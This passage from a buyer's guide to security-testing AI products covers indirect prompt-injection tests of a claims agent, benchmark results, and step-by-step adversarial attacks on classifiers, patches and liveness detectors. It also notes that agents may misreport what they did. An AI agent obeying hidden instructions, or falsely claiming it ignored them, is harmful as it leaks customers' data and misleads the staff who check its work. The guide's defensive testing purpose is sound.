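Free software can do much of this testing. Agent Security Index's *The best AI red teaming tools in 2026* (2026) compares 16 tools using their published documentation, without testing them. The table shows four of the main open-source ones as of 9 November 2026.

| Tool | Owner or maintainer | Main use | Latest release |
|---|---|---|---|
| garak | NVIDIA | Scanning a model for jailbreaks, injection and leaks | 16 October 2026 |
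| PyRIT | Microsoft | Writing scripts for attacks over several turns | 4 September 2026 |
| Inspect | UK AISI | Evaluating models and agents in general | 7 November 2026 |
| Promptfoo | OpenAI | Testing a whole application each time it changes | 25 October 2026 |

The insurer could use garak for the static set and PyRIT for the automated attacker. *Red team your AI model with garak* (Aracan, 2026) introduces garak to teams that have built a chatbot on an open-weight model, but garak can also test hosted models. Inspect suits a buyer that wants to run its own cases, apply its own grading rules and keep detailed logs. HackAgent, the tool Franco used, is also open source and comes from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, where Franco works.

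Promptfoo was an independent company until OpenAI bought it. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI’s Promptfoo Deal Plugs Agentic AI Testing Gap* reported in March 2026 that OpenAI planned to build the technology into its own business platform and keep the existing tools open source. According to its project page, Promptfoo now belongs to OpenAI and still has an open-source licence. Anyone can therefore inspect its tests, but a buyer that uses it on an OpenAI model relies on a tool controlled by the model's developer. Also running a tool from another organisation is a simple precaution.

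The buyer should check whether a tool sends the buyer's data to an outside model, as it would with a hired tester. It also has to add its own test cases. No ready-made scan includes the travel insurer's exclusions, so a clean report would not cover the insurer's main worry.

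## How can a buyer test an AI agent with its tools and data?

The travel insurer's website assistant could only write text, so the worst an attacker could get from it was bad answers. An AI agent can also look up records, send messages and change files. To test one, a buyer has to attack the whole system, which includes the model, its instructions, the documents it reads, any information it saves between tasks, its tools and its permissions.

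An agent's inputs, memory and tools can each change the result of a security test. A model that ignores a hidden instruction in an email might follow the same instruction in a scanned receipt. If the agent keeps notes, it may copy an attacker's text into them and act on it days later. A search tool that accepts any name exposes the whole database, but restricting it to the current customer's record limits what an attacker can steal.

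A model's resistance to attacks in chat is weak evidence of its resistance as an agent. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports OpenAI's own figures for GPT-5.6 Sol. The model failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks, which arrive in the chat itself, and on average failed on 3.77% of attacks hidden in content it processed as an agent.

Gray Swan found a similar gap in 2025, when almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attacks on agents built on 22 models. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that indirect attacks succeeded 27.1% of the time and direct attacks 5.7%. The average across both was 12.7%, but Gray Swan gives rates of only 1.47% to 6.49% for individual models, so it must have counted attempts differently for the two sets of figures. The gap between indirect and direct attacks is therefore more informative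 than either percentage.

### An insurer's claims assistant

Suppose the insurer now builds an agent for routine claims. When a customer emails a claim, the agent reads the message and its attachments, looks up the customer's record, writes a note in the claim file and sends a reply. Staff approve every payment, but they rely on the agent's notes.

The insurer first lists every place where an outsider's text can reach the model.

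| Input | Who can put text there |
|---|---|
| Email subject, message and sender's name | Anyone |
| Attached documents and photographs | The claimant, or whoever produced the document, such as a clinic |
| Customer record | Customers, who can edit some fields on the insurer's website |
| Notes in the claim file | The agent, which may copy text from earlier emails |

The customer record is easy to overlook because it sits in the insurer's own database, but SalesBleed worked through text of this kind.

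Next, the insurer works out what an attacker might want and turns each goal into an action that it can check.

| Attacker's goal | Forbidden action |
|---|---|
| Steal another customer's data | Opening or sending the record of anyone except the claimant |
| Get a false claim paid | Writing that a document has passed a check that nobody made |
| Defraud other customers | Emailing an address that is not on the claim |
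| Avoid an investigation | Failing to refer a claim that the insurer's rules send to the fraud team |

Some test attacks should try to make the agent take harmful actions that look like normal work. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses scenarios designed this way. In one, a user asks an agent to check for urgent emails, and a hidden instruction makes the agent mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. Similarly, an attack could make the claims assistant send the right customer a polite reply that offers £4,000 instead of £400. A test that checked only for strange recipients or unusual tools would miss this.

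### Building a copy to attack

The insurer should attack a copy of the system that has the same model version, instructions, filters, tools and permissions. The insurer fills the copy with records for 200 invented customers and connects it to a mail server that stores outgoing messages without delivering them. The copy also needs the network isolation described earlier for hired testers.

Each invented record contains decoy data, such as a policy number and a phone number that appear nowhere else. If a decoy turns up in an outgoing email, the insurer knows that data leaked and which record it came from. The agent might translate or encode what it sends, so the insurer should also log every record the agent opens.

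After each attempt, the insurer resets the copy, including the agent's notes. Otherwise, an instruction the agent saved during attempt 12 could cause a failure that the insurer blames on attempt 13. To test the notes themselves, the insurer sends a hostile email and then, without a reset, an innocent one about the same claim. It checks whether the agent acts on any instruction it saved from the hostile email.

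*LivePI* (2026), a set of tests for agents, provides a simple way to generate attacks by combining a channel, a technique for presenting the hidden instruction and a malicious goal. It pairs each of three channels (emails, local documents and online code snippets) with ten techniques and five goals, which makes 150 cases. The insurer could combine its four inputs with six techniques and four goals to make 96 cases, then drop any that are impossible. Running each case ten times would take up to 960 runs.

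The techniques could include a plain request, a false notice from an administrator and text that imitates the model's own reasoning. Dziemian and colleagues found that imitated reasoning was the most successful of the 27 strategies they identified, but it worked in only 4.3% of attempts. After running its fixed cases, the insurer can give the same goals to an automated attacker and use the agent's logged actions as feedback.

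Before counting an attack as failed, the insurer should confirm that the agent read the hostile text, because an agent that never opened the attachment hasn't shown it can resist the attack. The insurer can check this in its logs. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes a browser test for which Anthropic selected environments where the model always encounters the attack.

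### Ready-made test environments

A buyer that is still choosing a model can begin with an existing environment. AgentDojo has four, which simulate an office, a travel agency, a bank and the chat service Slack. CAISI fixed faults in AgentDojo, added new attacks and released its version for anyone to use. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) describes another set, AgentPI, which covers the same four settings. Its Slack agent has nine tools and its office agent has 30. In one of AgentPI's attack types, parameter manipulation, the agent uses the expected tool with the wrong details, much as in the £4,000 reply.

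Gray Swan has also released the scenarios and scoring software from its 2026 competition, but it withheld most of the attacks. The 95 it published had all worked on an open-weight Qwen model and failed on every closed model. A buyer would therefore need its own attacks to seriously test a closed model.

These environments save programming work and let a buyer compare several models under the same conditions, but they don't replace a test in the copy.

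### Scoring what the agent did

The insurer scores each attempt by what the agent opened, wrote and sent, because the agent's own account is unreliable. The agent might open another customer's record and then report that it ignored a suspicious instruction. It might also quote the instruction in a summary without obeying it, which a careless grader could count as a successful attack.

A program can check for most of the forbidden actions by comparing recipients with the addresses on the claim and searching messages for decoys. A person may have to judge whether a note is false. If the agent opens a stranger's record but sends nothing, the insurer should record a partial success, as CAISI does in HijackEval.

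The insurer should also record whether its staff would have noticed the harmful action. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe, most attacks counted as successful only if the agent carried out the harmful action and its final reply gave no sign of it. Software checked the action, and a language model scored the reply. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but the language model judged that the reply gave no sign of it in only about half of those, so the published success rate is 8.5%. A buyer that counts every forbidden action will get higher rates than the competition did, even with the same model and attacks.

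The insurer then runs the same claims without any hostile text, because agents also make mistakes on their own. For example, if two customers are called Maria Lopez, the agent may open the wrong record. If it does so in 2% of runs without the hostile text and 3% of runs with it, most of these errors are not due to the attack.

The clean runs also measure how well the agent does its job. For 100 ordinary claims, the insurer counts how often the agent finds the right record, writes an accurate note and sends a suitable reply. The insurer should include some innocent messages that resemble attacks, such as a request to copy in the customer's husband or a clinic's bill that demands immediate payment. An agent that refuses to read attachments would resist every attack hidden in one, but it would be useless for handling claims. The insurer should therefore report the attack results and the ordinary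 results together, and measure both again whenever it adds a safeguard.

### Tailored and repeated attacks

CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* reports experiments from January 2025 that show how much a test's design affects its result. CAISI attacked agents built on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then among the models most resistant to hijacking in AgentDojo. Anthropic has since replaced that model, so the paper's percentages don't describe current products.

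The strongest attack already in use succeeded 11% of the time. Testers from CAISI and UK AISI then wrote new attacks specifically for this model. They developed these attacks on a random selection of the simulated office tasks and tested them on the rest, where the best one succeeded 81% of the time.

The new attacks also worked in banking, travel and Slack, although the testers had written them for the office environment. This matters for the insurer because an attacker who can't see its claims assistant can practise on a different email agent that uses the same model.

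CAISI also found that repeating attacks made them more likely to succeed. Attacks with five different goals succeeded 57% of the time on average, and the average rose to 80% when CAISI tried each one 25 times. An attacker could send the insurer 25 emails from different addresses at almost no cost. The share of cases in which the agent fails at least once in 25 tries therefore measures this risk better than the result of a single try.

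The five goals ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing the user's largest files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom. Attacks achieved some goals far more often than the 57% average and others far less often. Running a malicious program was easy and very damaging. Stealing the files had a low success rate, but CAISI argues that buyers should still take it seriously because the harm would be great.

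The insurer should therefore report a separate rate for each goal. An average of 10% across its four goals could mean that attempts to plant a false note succeed 40% of the time and attempts to steal a record never succeed, or the reverse. Staff might catch a false note before they pay the claim, but they can't undo the theft of a record.

### The 2026 Gray Swan competition

Gray Swan's next large competition tested only indirect injection. Dziemian and colleagues report that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios and succeeded 8,648 times. The scenarios covered agents that use tools, write code or operate a computer through its screen. Participants knew exactly which action they had to make the agent take and could read the conversation before writing their attack.

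The attack success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants found a working attack against Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the final results, and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37.

These rates come from models with less protection than customers may get. Gray Swan asked vendors to switch off their filters, and most models ran without extended thinking, in which a model reasons at length before it acts. Real attackers also usually know less about their target than the participants did. Each participant had only one turn per attempt, so the results don't cover attacks that build up over several emails.

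The rates also average skilled attacks with clumsy ones, and a real attacker would reuse whatever worked. On an earlier Gray Swan benchmark of strong attacks, attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. Multiplying the expected number of hostile emails by 0.5% therefore wouldn't give a buyer a reliable forecast of how many would succeed.

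Dziemian and colleagues then tried 2,679 successful attacks on all the models. The 44 attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time against each of the other models. Attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, never worked on Opus 4.5. One family of nearly identical attacks worked in 21 scenarios and against nine models.

Attacks that had worked on a model didn't always work again on the same model. A buyer that can't immediately reproduce a hired tester's working attack should therefore try several more times before dismissing it.

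### Choosing between models

Resistance to injection is worth considering when choosing a model, since the weakest model in the competition failed 17 times as often as the strongest. General ability is a poor guide to this resistance. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had similar scores on a difficult science test, but Gemini's failure rate was 8.5% and Kimi's was 4.8%. Resistance depended more on which developer had trained the model than on its general ability.

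A buyer should look for results from the setting closest to its own. The claims assistant uses tools, and in tool-use scenarios Opus 4.5 failed 0.6% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 8.9%. The gap was wider for agents that operate a computer through its screen, where Opus 4.5 failed 1.1% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 16.2%.

The transfer results also suggest that an attack that beats a strong model is worth trying on every other candidate. A collection of attacks developed against weak models may make a strong model look safer than it is. Before the insurer moves its agent to a cheaper model, it should rerun every attack that worked on the old one.

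The sponsors had an interest in the outcome. Anthropic proposed the competition and commented on the paper, and its models did best. But Gray Swan hid the models' names from participants, competitors such as OpenAI and Meta were also involved, and CAISI and UK AISI gave feedback on the scoring. CAISI considers such comparisons useful to organisations choosing a model for an agent.

### Results from later rounds

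In March 2026, *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) announced plans for quarterly updates with new scenarios and models. Some newer results have appeared in Anthropic's system cards. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces results from July, when attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time against Claude Opus 5 and 20.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. The smaller GPT-5.6 models, Terra and Luna, did worse, at 30.4% and 43.9%. OpenAI's own tests of indirect attacks reversed the order of the three GPT-5.6 models, with Luna failing least often and Sol most often, so neither ranking is a safe guide.

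By September, Gray Swan had updated the benchmark, and Anthropic reported results for 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios. The attack success rate against Opus 5 within 15 attempts rose from 2.0% to 4.8%, largely because the set of attacks had changed. The rate was 1.0% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 9.2% for Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another developer. Anthropic left out models that participants had attacked in the recent competitions, because many of the attacks would have been tailored to them.

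Anthropic also reports its own browser test and tests that use Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker. The table shows results with extended thinking on. Where a cell has two figures, the second is the rate with extra safeguards against injection.

| Test | What the rate counts | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan benchmark, September | Success within 15 attempts | 4.8% | 1.0% |
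| Coding, earlier version of Shade | Successful attempts | 2.68% / 0.39% | 9.26% / 2.05% |
| Coding, stronger version of Shade | Successful attempts | 90.93% / 18.21% | 56.87% / 12.80% |
| Operating a computer, Shade | Successful attempts | 0.18% / 0.18% | 0.07% / 0.07% |
| Browser, attacks first developed on an older model | Successful attempts | 2.09% / 0% | 2.64% / 0% |

The same document therefore gives Opus 5 a rate of 4.8% in one test and 90.93% in another. Gray Swan trained the stronger version of Shade on the same 40 scenarios used in the test, an advantage few criminals would have. Anthropic regards the result as a stress test, but it is still a useful warning to buyers who have read articles such as The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, which reports that no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. That result covers Anthropic's own software with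 its safeguards on, so a company that connects Opus 5 to a browser with different software can't assume the same protection.

The coding tests also exposed a weakness that testing the model alone would have missed. When a classifier detects a possible cybersecurity or biology request, Anthropic's service can pass it to an older model. In the test with the stronger attacker, about 64% of the requests meant for Fable 5.1 went to Claude Opus 4.8, and every successful attack was against Opus 4.8. Fable 5.1 answered 2,826 requests itself without failure, though those requests may have contained milder attacks, since the classifier had let them through. Because customers use the whole service, a buyer should record which model produced each answer, if the service provides that information.

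### Testing a closed product

The insurer might buy a finished claims assistant instead of building one. Even without seeing the product's system prompt or tools, the insurer controls much of the product's input and some of the systems it acts on.

The insurer should ask the vendor for a separate test account, permission to attack it and a way to load invented customers. It can then give the product ordinary tasks and observe which data and tools it uses. For example, if the assistant answers a question about an old claim, that suggests it can search the archive. The permissions that the product requests during installation also indicate which tools it has. A product that asks to send email on the insurer's behalf probably has a tool for doing so.

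Hostile documents, decoy records and invented mailboxes work the same way here as in the copy. The insurer can check the results in systems it runs, such as its mail server and the access log of its customer database. It can also put a unique link to its own website in each test document and see whether anything opens it. A visit shows that the product or its surrounding software can reach outside websites, which might give an attacker a way to send data out. It doesn't prove that the model followed an instruction, because some security scanners open links automatically.

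Some harmful actions leave no clear trace. If the product rates claims as low or high risk, the insurer can submit the same invented claim twice, once with a hidden instruction to rate it as low risk and once with harmless text of similar length. It should repeat this with, say, 30 different claims and use a new customer each time, in case the product remembers earlier ones. If the versions with the instruction get low-risk ratings much more often, the attack works, even though the insurer never sees how the product reached its decision.

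The test is still worth running if the insurer doesn't know the product's instructions, though attacks are harder to design. Participants in Gray Swan's 2026 competition couldn't see the full descriptions of the agents' tools either. The insurer mainly loses the ability to explain a result. For example, an attack email might fail only because the product lacks a tool, and the insurer wouldn't know that the same email could succeed if the vendor added that tool in an update.

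The insurer also can't see actions that stay inside the vendor's systems. If the product sends claim documents to another company's model or saves an attacker's text in a memory that the insurer can't open, the insurer's logs may not record it. The insurer should ask the vendor for a log of the test account's tool calls, including the time of each call, the tool and the data sent to it. If the vendor refuses, the insurer can report which forbidden actions it saw and which it couldn't observe, but it shouldn't count the actions it couldn't observe as passes.

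## How can a buyer test a purchased classifier?

A purchased classifier might score loan applications for risk, label files as safe or malicious, match a face to a passport photo or find pedestrians in a camera image. It's easier to evaluate than an agent because a program can compare its output, a label or a number, with the right answer. It's also simpler to attack, because the attacker just changes the input until the label changes, as TheMailer does with emails that a spam filter has blocked.

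### The attacker's problem

Let *F* be the classifier, *x* an input and *y* its correct label. The attacker looks for a change Δ such that

*F*(*x* + Δ) ≠ *y* and ‖Δ‖ ≤ ε

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, define the problem for images as finding a change, no larger than a set size ε, that makes the classifier get the changed image wrong.

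Two common measures of the size of a change are the largest change to any single value and the square root of the sum of the squared changes. If an attacker changes one pixel by 0.03 and another by 0.04, the first measure gives 0.04 and the second gives 0.05. With pixel values from 0 to 1, a limit of 0.05 on the first measure lets the attacker make every pixel lighter or darker by up to about 13 of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file.

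Attackers have a harder time finding an input that produces one particular wrong label, such as the name of an employee whose face opens a door, than finding one that produces any wrong label.

### Changes that fit the domain

Attacks on a loan classifier need different limits from the pixel-change limits used for images. An applicant can overstate their income or ask for a longer term, but can't edit the credit bureau's records. The fields also have to agree with each other. A loan of £10,000 at 1% a month over 36 months has a monthly instalment of £332. If an attack lowers the instalment to £300 without changing the other fields, the lender's software can reject the application before it reaches the classifier.

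In *FraudBench*, Zeng, Bi and colleagues (2026) measured how much these rules matter by attacking a neural network trained on real loan data, with full access to its weights. When they ignored the rules during the attack and discarded impossible applications afterwards, an average of 3.7 successful attacks remained per run. When they applied the instalment formula at every step and changed only fields that a borrower controls, the average was 2,832.3. A tester who used the first method would have concluded that the model was almost immune to attack.

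Restricting what the attacker can edit can also greatly reduce the number of successful attacks. On data about online card payments, attacks that respected the rules succeeded 93.7 times on average, but only 4.3 times when the attacker couldn't edit the payment company's internal fields, which the model mostly relied on.

A lender testing a classifier should write down which fields an applicant can change, by how much, and which other fields must change with them. Likewise, an altered malware file must still run and do its damage. *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (Silva, Maia and colleagues, 2026) presents AURORA, a free tool for testing classifiers that work on tables of data. Four of AURORA's five attacks need only queries to the classifier, and the tool gives less weight to attacks that produce implausible records.

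### Attacks that use the scores

Some classifiers return a score for each label, such as "malicious 0.91, safe 0.09". An attacker can then tell whether a change helped even when the label stays the same. Square Attack, which Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, developed for images, works as follows:

1. Set a size limit ε and a query budget, and add some random noise to the image.
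2. Pick a square at a random position and change the pixels inside it by the maximum amount, up or down.
3. Send the image to the classifier. Subtract the highest score of any wrong label from the score of the correct label.
4. Keep the change if this difference fell, and undo it otherwise.
5. Stop if the difference is below zero, because the label is now wrong. Otherwise, return to step 2, using smaller squares as the search goes on.

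A lender could adapt this by randomly changing a few of the applicant's fields instead of a square of pixels. It would then recalculate the instalment and keep the change if the risk score fell.

### Attacks that see only the label

Many products return only a decision, such as "approved" or "declined". Most small changes then have no visible effect, so the tester starts from an input that the classifier already gets wrong and works back towards the original. HopSkipJump, from Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, does this in four steps:

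1. Add noise to the original until the label changes.
2. Try the point halfway between the original and the altered version, and keep halving the gap until the label flips with a tiny change. This point lies on the classifier's decision boundary.
3. Make many small random changes around that point. Those that produce the wrong label show roughly which way the boundary slopes.
4. Move in that direction, return to step 2, and stop when the altered input is close enough to the original or the budget runs out.

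Newer methods need far fewer queries. Liu and colleagues start with a pattern based on the image's textures, then reverse the change in groups of pixels at a time. The table shows the share of 200 images on which each method succeeded against ResNet-50, a standard image classifier without special defences. Each pixel could change by at most 0.05. ADBA was the strongest earlier method in most of their comparisons.

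| Maximum queries per image | HopSkipJump | ADBA | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6.0% | 22.5% | 55.0% |
| 100 | 15.0% | 49.5% | 66.0% |
| 500 | 20.5% | 87.5% | 92.0% |
| 1,000 | 20.5% | 93.5% | 97.5% |
| 3,000 | 23.0% | 99.0% | 100.0% |

A buyer who ran only the HopSkipJump attack would have found this classifier fairly robust at any budget. Liu and colleagues also attacked four commercial image-labelling services, including Google's and Baidu's, and typically needed only 10 to 20 queries, so hiding the scores gives a vendor little protection.

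### What the queries cost

Testing 200 inputs with up to 1,000 queries each takes at most 200,000 queries. *From Head to Tail* (2025) puts the price of commercial face recognition at $0.001 or more per query, so using the full budget would cost at least $200. Text classifiers can be much cheaper to test. In *FlipJev* (2026), researchers looked for short endings that change a commercial model's decision about a document. Their searches on emails took 47,183 queries and cost $2.48, and the whole project cost about $136.

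The vendor may notice thousands of nearly identical inputs, but the buyer shouldn't count on such monitoring to stop criminals. Blacklight, a defence designed to spot series of similar queries, did not detect the attack by Liu and colleagues at all.

### Attacks from a substitute model

As with language models, a tester can avoid most of these queries by developing attacks on a substitute model. The buyer can train one for the same task, either on its own labelled data or, if the contract allows, on inputs that the purchased model has labelled.

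Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, show that results from research models can be poor predictors of how a product behaves. They used substitute models to design printed patches meant to hide traffic signs, then drove four popular car models past the signs. Earlier papers had reported that such attacks carried over to other research models 51.6% of the time on average. On the cars, 28 of the 30 combinations of attack, substitute, sign and car failed in all three runs. The other two, both against stop signs on the same car model, worked every time.

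Part of the explanation lies outside the classifier. Three of the four cars kept a detected sign in memory until they had driven past it, even if the researchers had removed it a minute earlier, so the attack failed if the camera recognised the sign for just one second. The vulnerable car also had this memory, so a manufacturer couldn't rely on the memory as a defence.

### Accuracy under attack

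Ordinary accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that the classifier labels correctly. Accuracy under attack is the share that it still labels correctly after the tester has tried to alter each one within the limit. Suppose a classifier labels 950 of 1,000 photographs correctly, and the tester finds changes that make it mislabel 380 of those 950. Ordinary accuracy is 95%, and accuracy under attack is 570 out of 1,000, or 57%. The attack success rate is 380 out of 950, or 40%. The 50 photographs that the classifier mislabeled from the start lower both accuracy figures but are excluded from the attack success rate.

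A fraud classifier can miss most fraud and still have high accuracy, because nearly all payments are legitimate. Suppose a bank tests 10,000 payments, of which 100 are fraudulent, and only the fraudsters alter theirs to avoid detection. If the classifier misses all 100 but clears every legitimate payment, its accuracy is still 99%.

| | Without attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Frauds caught, out of 100 | 80 | 20 |
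| Legitimate payments approved, out of 9,900 | 9,800 | 9,800 |
| Accuracy | 98.8% | 98.2% |

Accuracy falls by 0.6 percentage points while the number of missed frauds rises from 20 to 80. The bank should report the share of frauds caught and count only changes that help a criminal.

A buyer should run at least two different attacks and count an input as safe only if every attack on it fails. Zeng and colleagues attacked XGBoost, a common type of fraud model that combines many decision trees, on credit card data. They used a score from 0 to 1 that is high only when a model ranks frauds above legitimate payments. The model scored 0.774 under Square Attack and 0.002 under HopSkipJump. Part of the gap may come from HopSkipJump making larger changes, but a bank that had tried only Square Attack would have missed this weakness.

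### A guarantee from queries alone

Even then, a better attack could succeed where both failed. Randomised smoothing provides a guarantee that covers every change up to a certain size. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved the version below in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019).

The tester makes many copies of an input, adds different random noise to each one and asks the classifier to label them all. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The most common label becomes the answer of a new, "smoothed" classifier. If the classifier gives that label to a share *p* of all possible noisy copies, and *p* is more than half, no change smaller than

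*R* = σΦ⁻¹(*p*)

can alter the smoothed classifier's answer. *R* uses the second measure of size, the square root of the summed squares. Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *z*, and Φ⁻¹ reverses it, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28. With σ = 0.5 and *p* = 0.9, *R* is 0.5 × 1.28, or about 0.64.

The formula works because the noisy copies of an input overlap heavily with those of a slightly altered input. At worst, a change of size *d* reduces the winning label's share from *p* to Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*) − *d*/σ). That share stays above one half, and the label keeps winning, as long as *d* is smaller than σΦ⁻¹(*p*).

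The tester has to estimate *p* from a sample and should choose a cautiously low value. If 930 of 1,000 noisy copies get the same label, the tester can be 99.9% confident that *p* is at least 0.9, and should use 0.9 rather than 0.93.

The guarantee applies to the smoothed classifier, not the one the buyer bought. To benefit from it, the buyer would have to use the smoothed version for every decision. With 1,000 copies per input and a price of $0.001 per query, each decision would cost $1.

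Smoothing also reduces accuracy, because noise hides details that the classifier needs. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, Cohen and colleagues could guarantee correct answers for 49% of images against changes smaller than 0.5. Ordinary classifiers of that period got about three-quarters of unaltered images right. A purchased model will probably do worse than Cohen and colleagues' model if its developer never trained it on noisy images.

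The guarantee also covers only tiny changes. A typical ImageNet input has about 150,000 values, and a total change of 0.64 spread evenly over them alters each by less than half of one brightness step. The attacks in the table above could change every value by up to 13 steps, which is far outside the guarantee. This kind of noise makes little sense for loan applications, because you can't add a small random amount to a category such as the loan's purpose.

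### Printed patches

An attacker who can't edit the camera's image can still alter the scene in front of it. In *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025), researchers attached a printed A4 patch to a pedestrian's chest and filmed from a car moving at about 7 km/h. The detectors failed to find the pedestrian. When the same person held a blank sheet, the detectors found the person with a confidence above 0.9, so the printed pattern caused the failure, not the paper.

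Distance and light affect how well a printed adversarial patch works. In *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025), a detector's average precision, a standard measure of its accuracy, rose from 60% to 85% as its distance from the patch increased from 0 to 9 metres. The patch was also less effective in brighter light. One defence that did well on digital images did worse than many others in the physical test because it tended to mistake people for patches.

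A buyer of a camera system that detects intruders could test an adversarial patch at three distances, three angles and two light levels. At 20 trials per combination, the number used in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026), the buyer would run 360 trials with the patch and another 360 with a blank sheet. The buyer should record whether the alarm went off, because a system that misses a person in most frames may still raise the alarm.

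### Presentation attacks on face recognition

In a presentation attack, someone shows the camera a photograph, video or mask of another person. Vendors sell liveness detectors to catch this. Passive detectors analyze an ordinary selfie, while active ones require an action from the user, such as blinking or turning their head.

The US Department of Homeland Security tested 18 of these systems, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable*. Three of the six active systems met the required limit on accepted attacks, but only one of the 12 passive systems did. That system, from Paravision, accepted 1.7% of attacks and rejected fewer than 0.5% of real users. The department didn't name the systems in its results, so a buyer should ask whether its vendor took part and which results are the vendor's.

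A buyer can run a smaller test with staff who agree to let colleagues impersonate them using printed photographs and videos on a tablet. The results should include both the share of attacks the classifier accepts and the share of real users it rejects.

The rate of wrongful rejections can change greatly with the lighting. Howard, Plesh and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios*, tested nine commercial passive systems on real users with three types of phone. In office light, seven of the nine kept wrongful rejections below 3% on every phone. In low light, only one did. Another system rejected nobody in office light but 66% of iPhone users in low light. If a bank's customers open accounts at home in the evening, the bank should run both parts of its test in dim rooms, since a vendor that loosens its settings to let those customers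 in may also let in more attackers.

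## How much does a measured attack success rate prove?

An attack success rate describes the attempts in one test. How well it predicts what will happen in use depends on how many attempts the tester made, how similar they were, how often the grader was wrong, and whether real attackers will use better methods.

### When no attack succeeds

Suppose the insurer makes 300 attempts to hijack its claims assistant and none succeeds. If each attempt independently had a 1% chance of success, the chance of 300 failures in a row would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. A higher rate would make that result even less likely, so the insurer can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 1%, but it can't conclude that the rate is zero. Dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives roughly this upper bound, so 60 attempts without a success give a bound of 5% and 3,000 give 0.1%.

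If some attacks succeed, the usual measure of uncertainty is the standard error. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives it as √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the observed rate and *n* is the number of attempts. Twelve successes in 300 attempts give a rate of 4% and a standard error of 1.1 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, from 1.8% to 6.2%. If no attacks succeed, the formula gives a standard error of zero, so it can't be used to measure the uncertainty.

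### Attempts that resemble each other

These calculations assume that attempts are independent. Attempts on the same scenario usually aren't, because a model that resists a hidden instruction once will probably resist it again. If each scenario gets *m* attempts, and *ρ* is the correlation between the outcomes of attempts on the same scenario, then *n* attempts are worth only

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

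independent ones. Suppose the insurer's 300 attempts were 30 scenarios repeated ten times each, with a correlation of 0.5. They count as 300/5.5, or about 55 independent attempts, and the upper bound rises from 1% to about 5.5%. The table shows other ways to spend 300 attempts, with the same correlation.

| Test | Equivalent independent attempts | Upper bound if none succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 300 scenarios, once each | 300 | 1% |
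| 100 scenarios, 3 times each | 150 | 2% |
| 60 scenarios, 5 times each | 100 | 3% |
| 30 scenarios, 10 times each | 55 | 5.5% |

The correlation of 0.5 is an assumption. The insurer can't estimate the correlation from a test with no successes, so it has to take a value from an earlier test or try several values. At a correlation of 1, the repeats add no information and the bound is 10%.

Miller examined a reading test that asks several questions about each passage. He found that accounting for this grouping tripled the standard error, which is equivalent to losing almost nine-tenths of the questions.

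NIST's *New Report*, published in February 2026, distinguishes a model's performance on a fixed set of questions from its performance on all similar questions. The insurer wants to know about emails that criminals haven't written yet, so it should add scenarios before it adds repeats. Repeating its 30 scenarios would tell it a lot if it cared only about those.

### What repeated tries give an attacker

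A low success rate per attempt can still mean a high risk. If each attempt has a 0.5% chance of success, an attacker who makes 200 independent attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.995^200).

The real chance may be lower, because some attack goals are much harder than others and extra tries at those add little. This is probably why 25 tries per attack raised CAISI's average success rate only to 80%. A vendor might also suspend the attacker's account.

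An attacker's real chance of success may also be higher, because attackers learn from failures. If the chance per try rises from 0.5% to 2% after the first 50 tries, the chance of succeeding at least once in 200 tries is about 96%.

Two published attack success rates are comparable only if the testers allowed the same number of tries. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes a study that reported 89% for its own jailbreak method and 31% for another method, GCG. The study collected 392 answers per request with its own method and only one with GCG. If each answer independently had even a 1% chance of success, 392 answers would give a 98% chance of at least one success. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent harmful requests to Llama 2 7B without any jailbreak, 50 times each at a high temperature, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least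 once. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier study had scored 88% on that model, though with a different grader.

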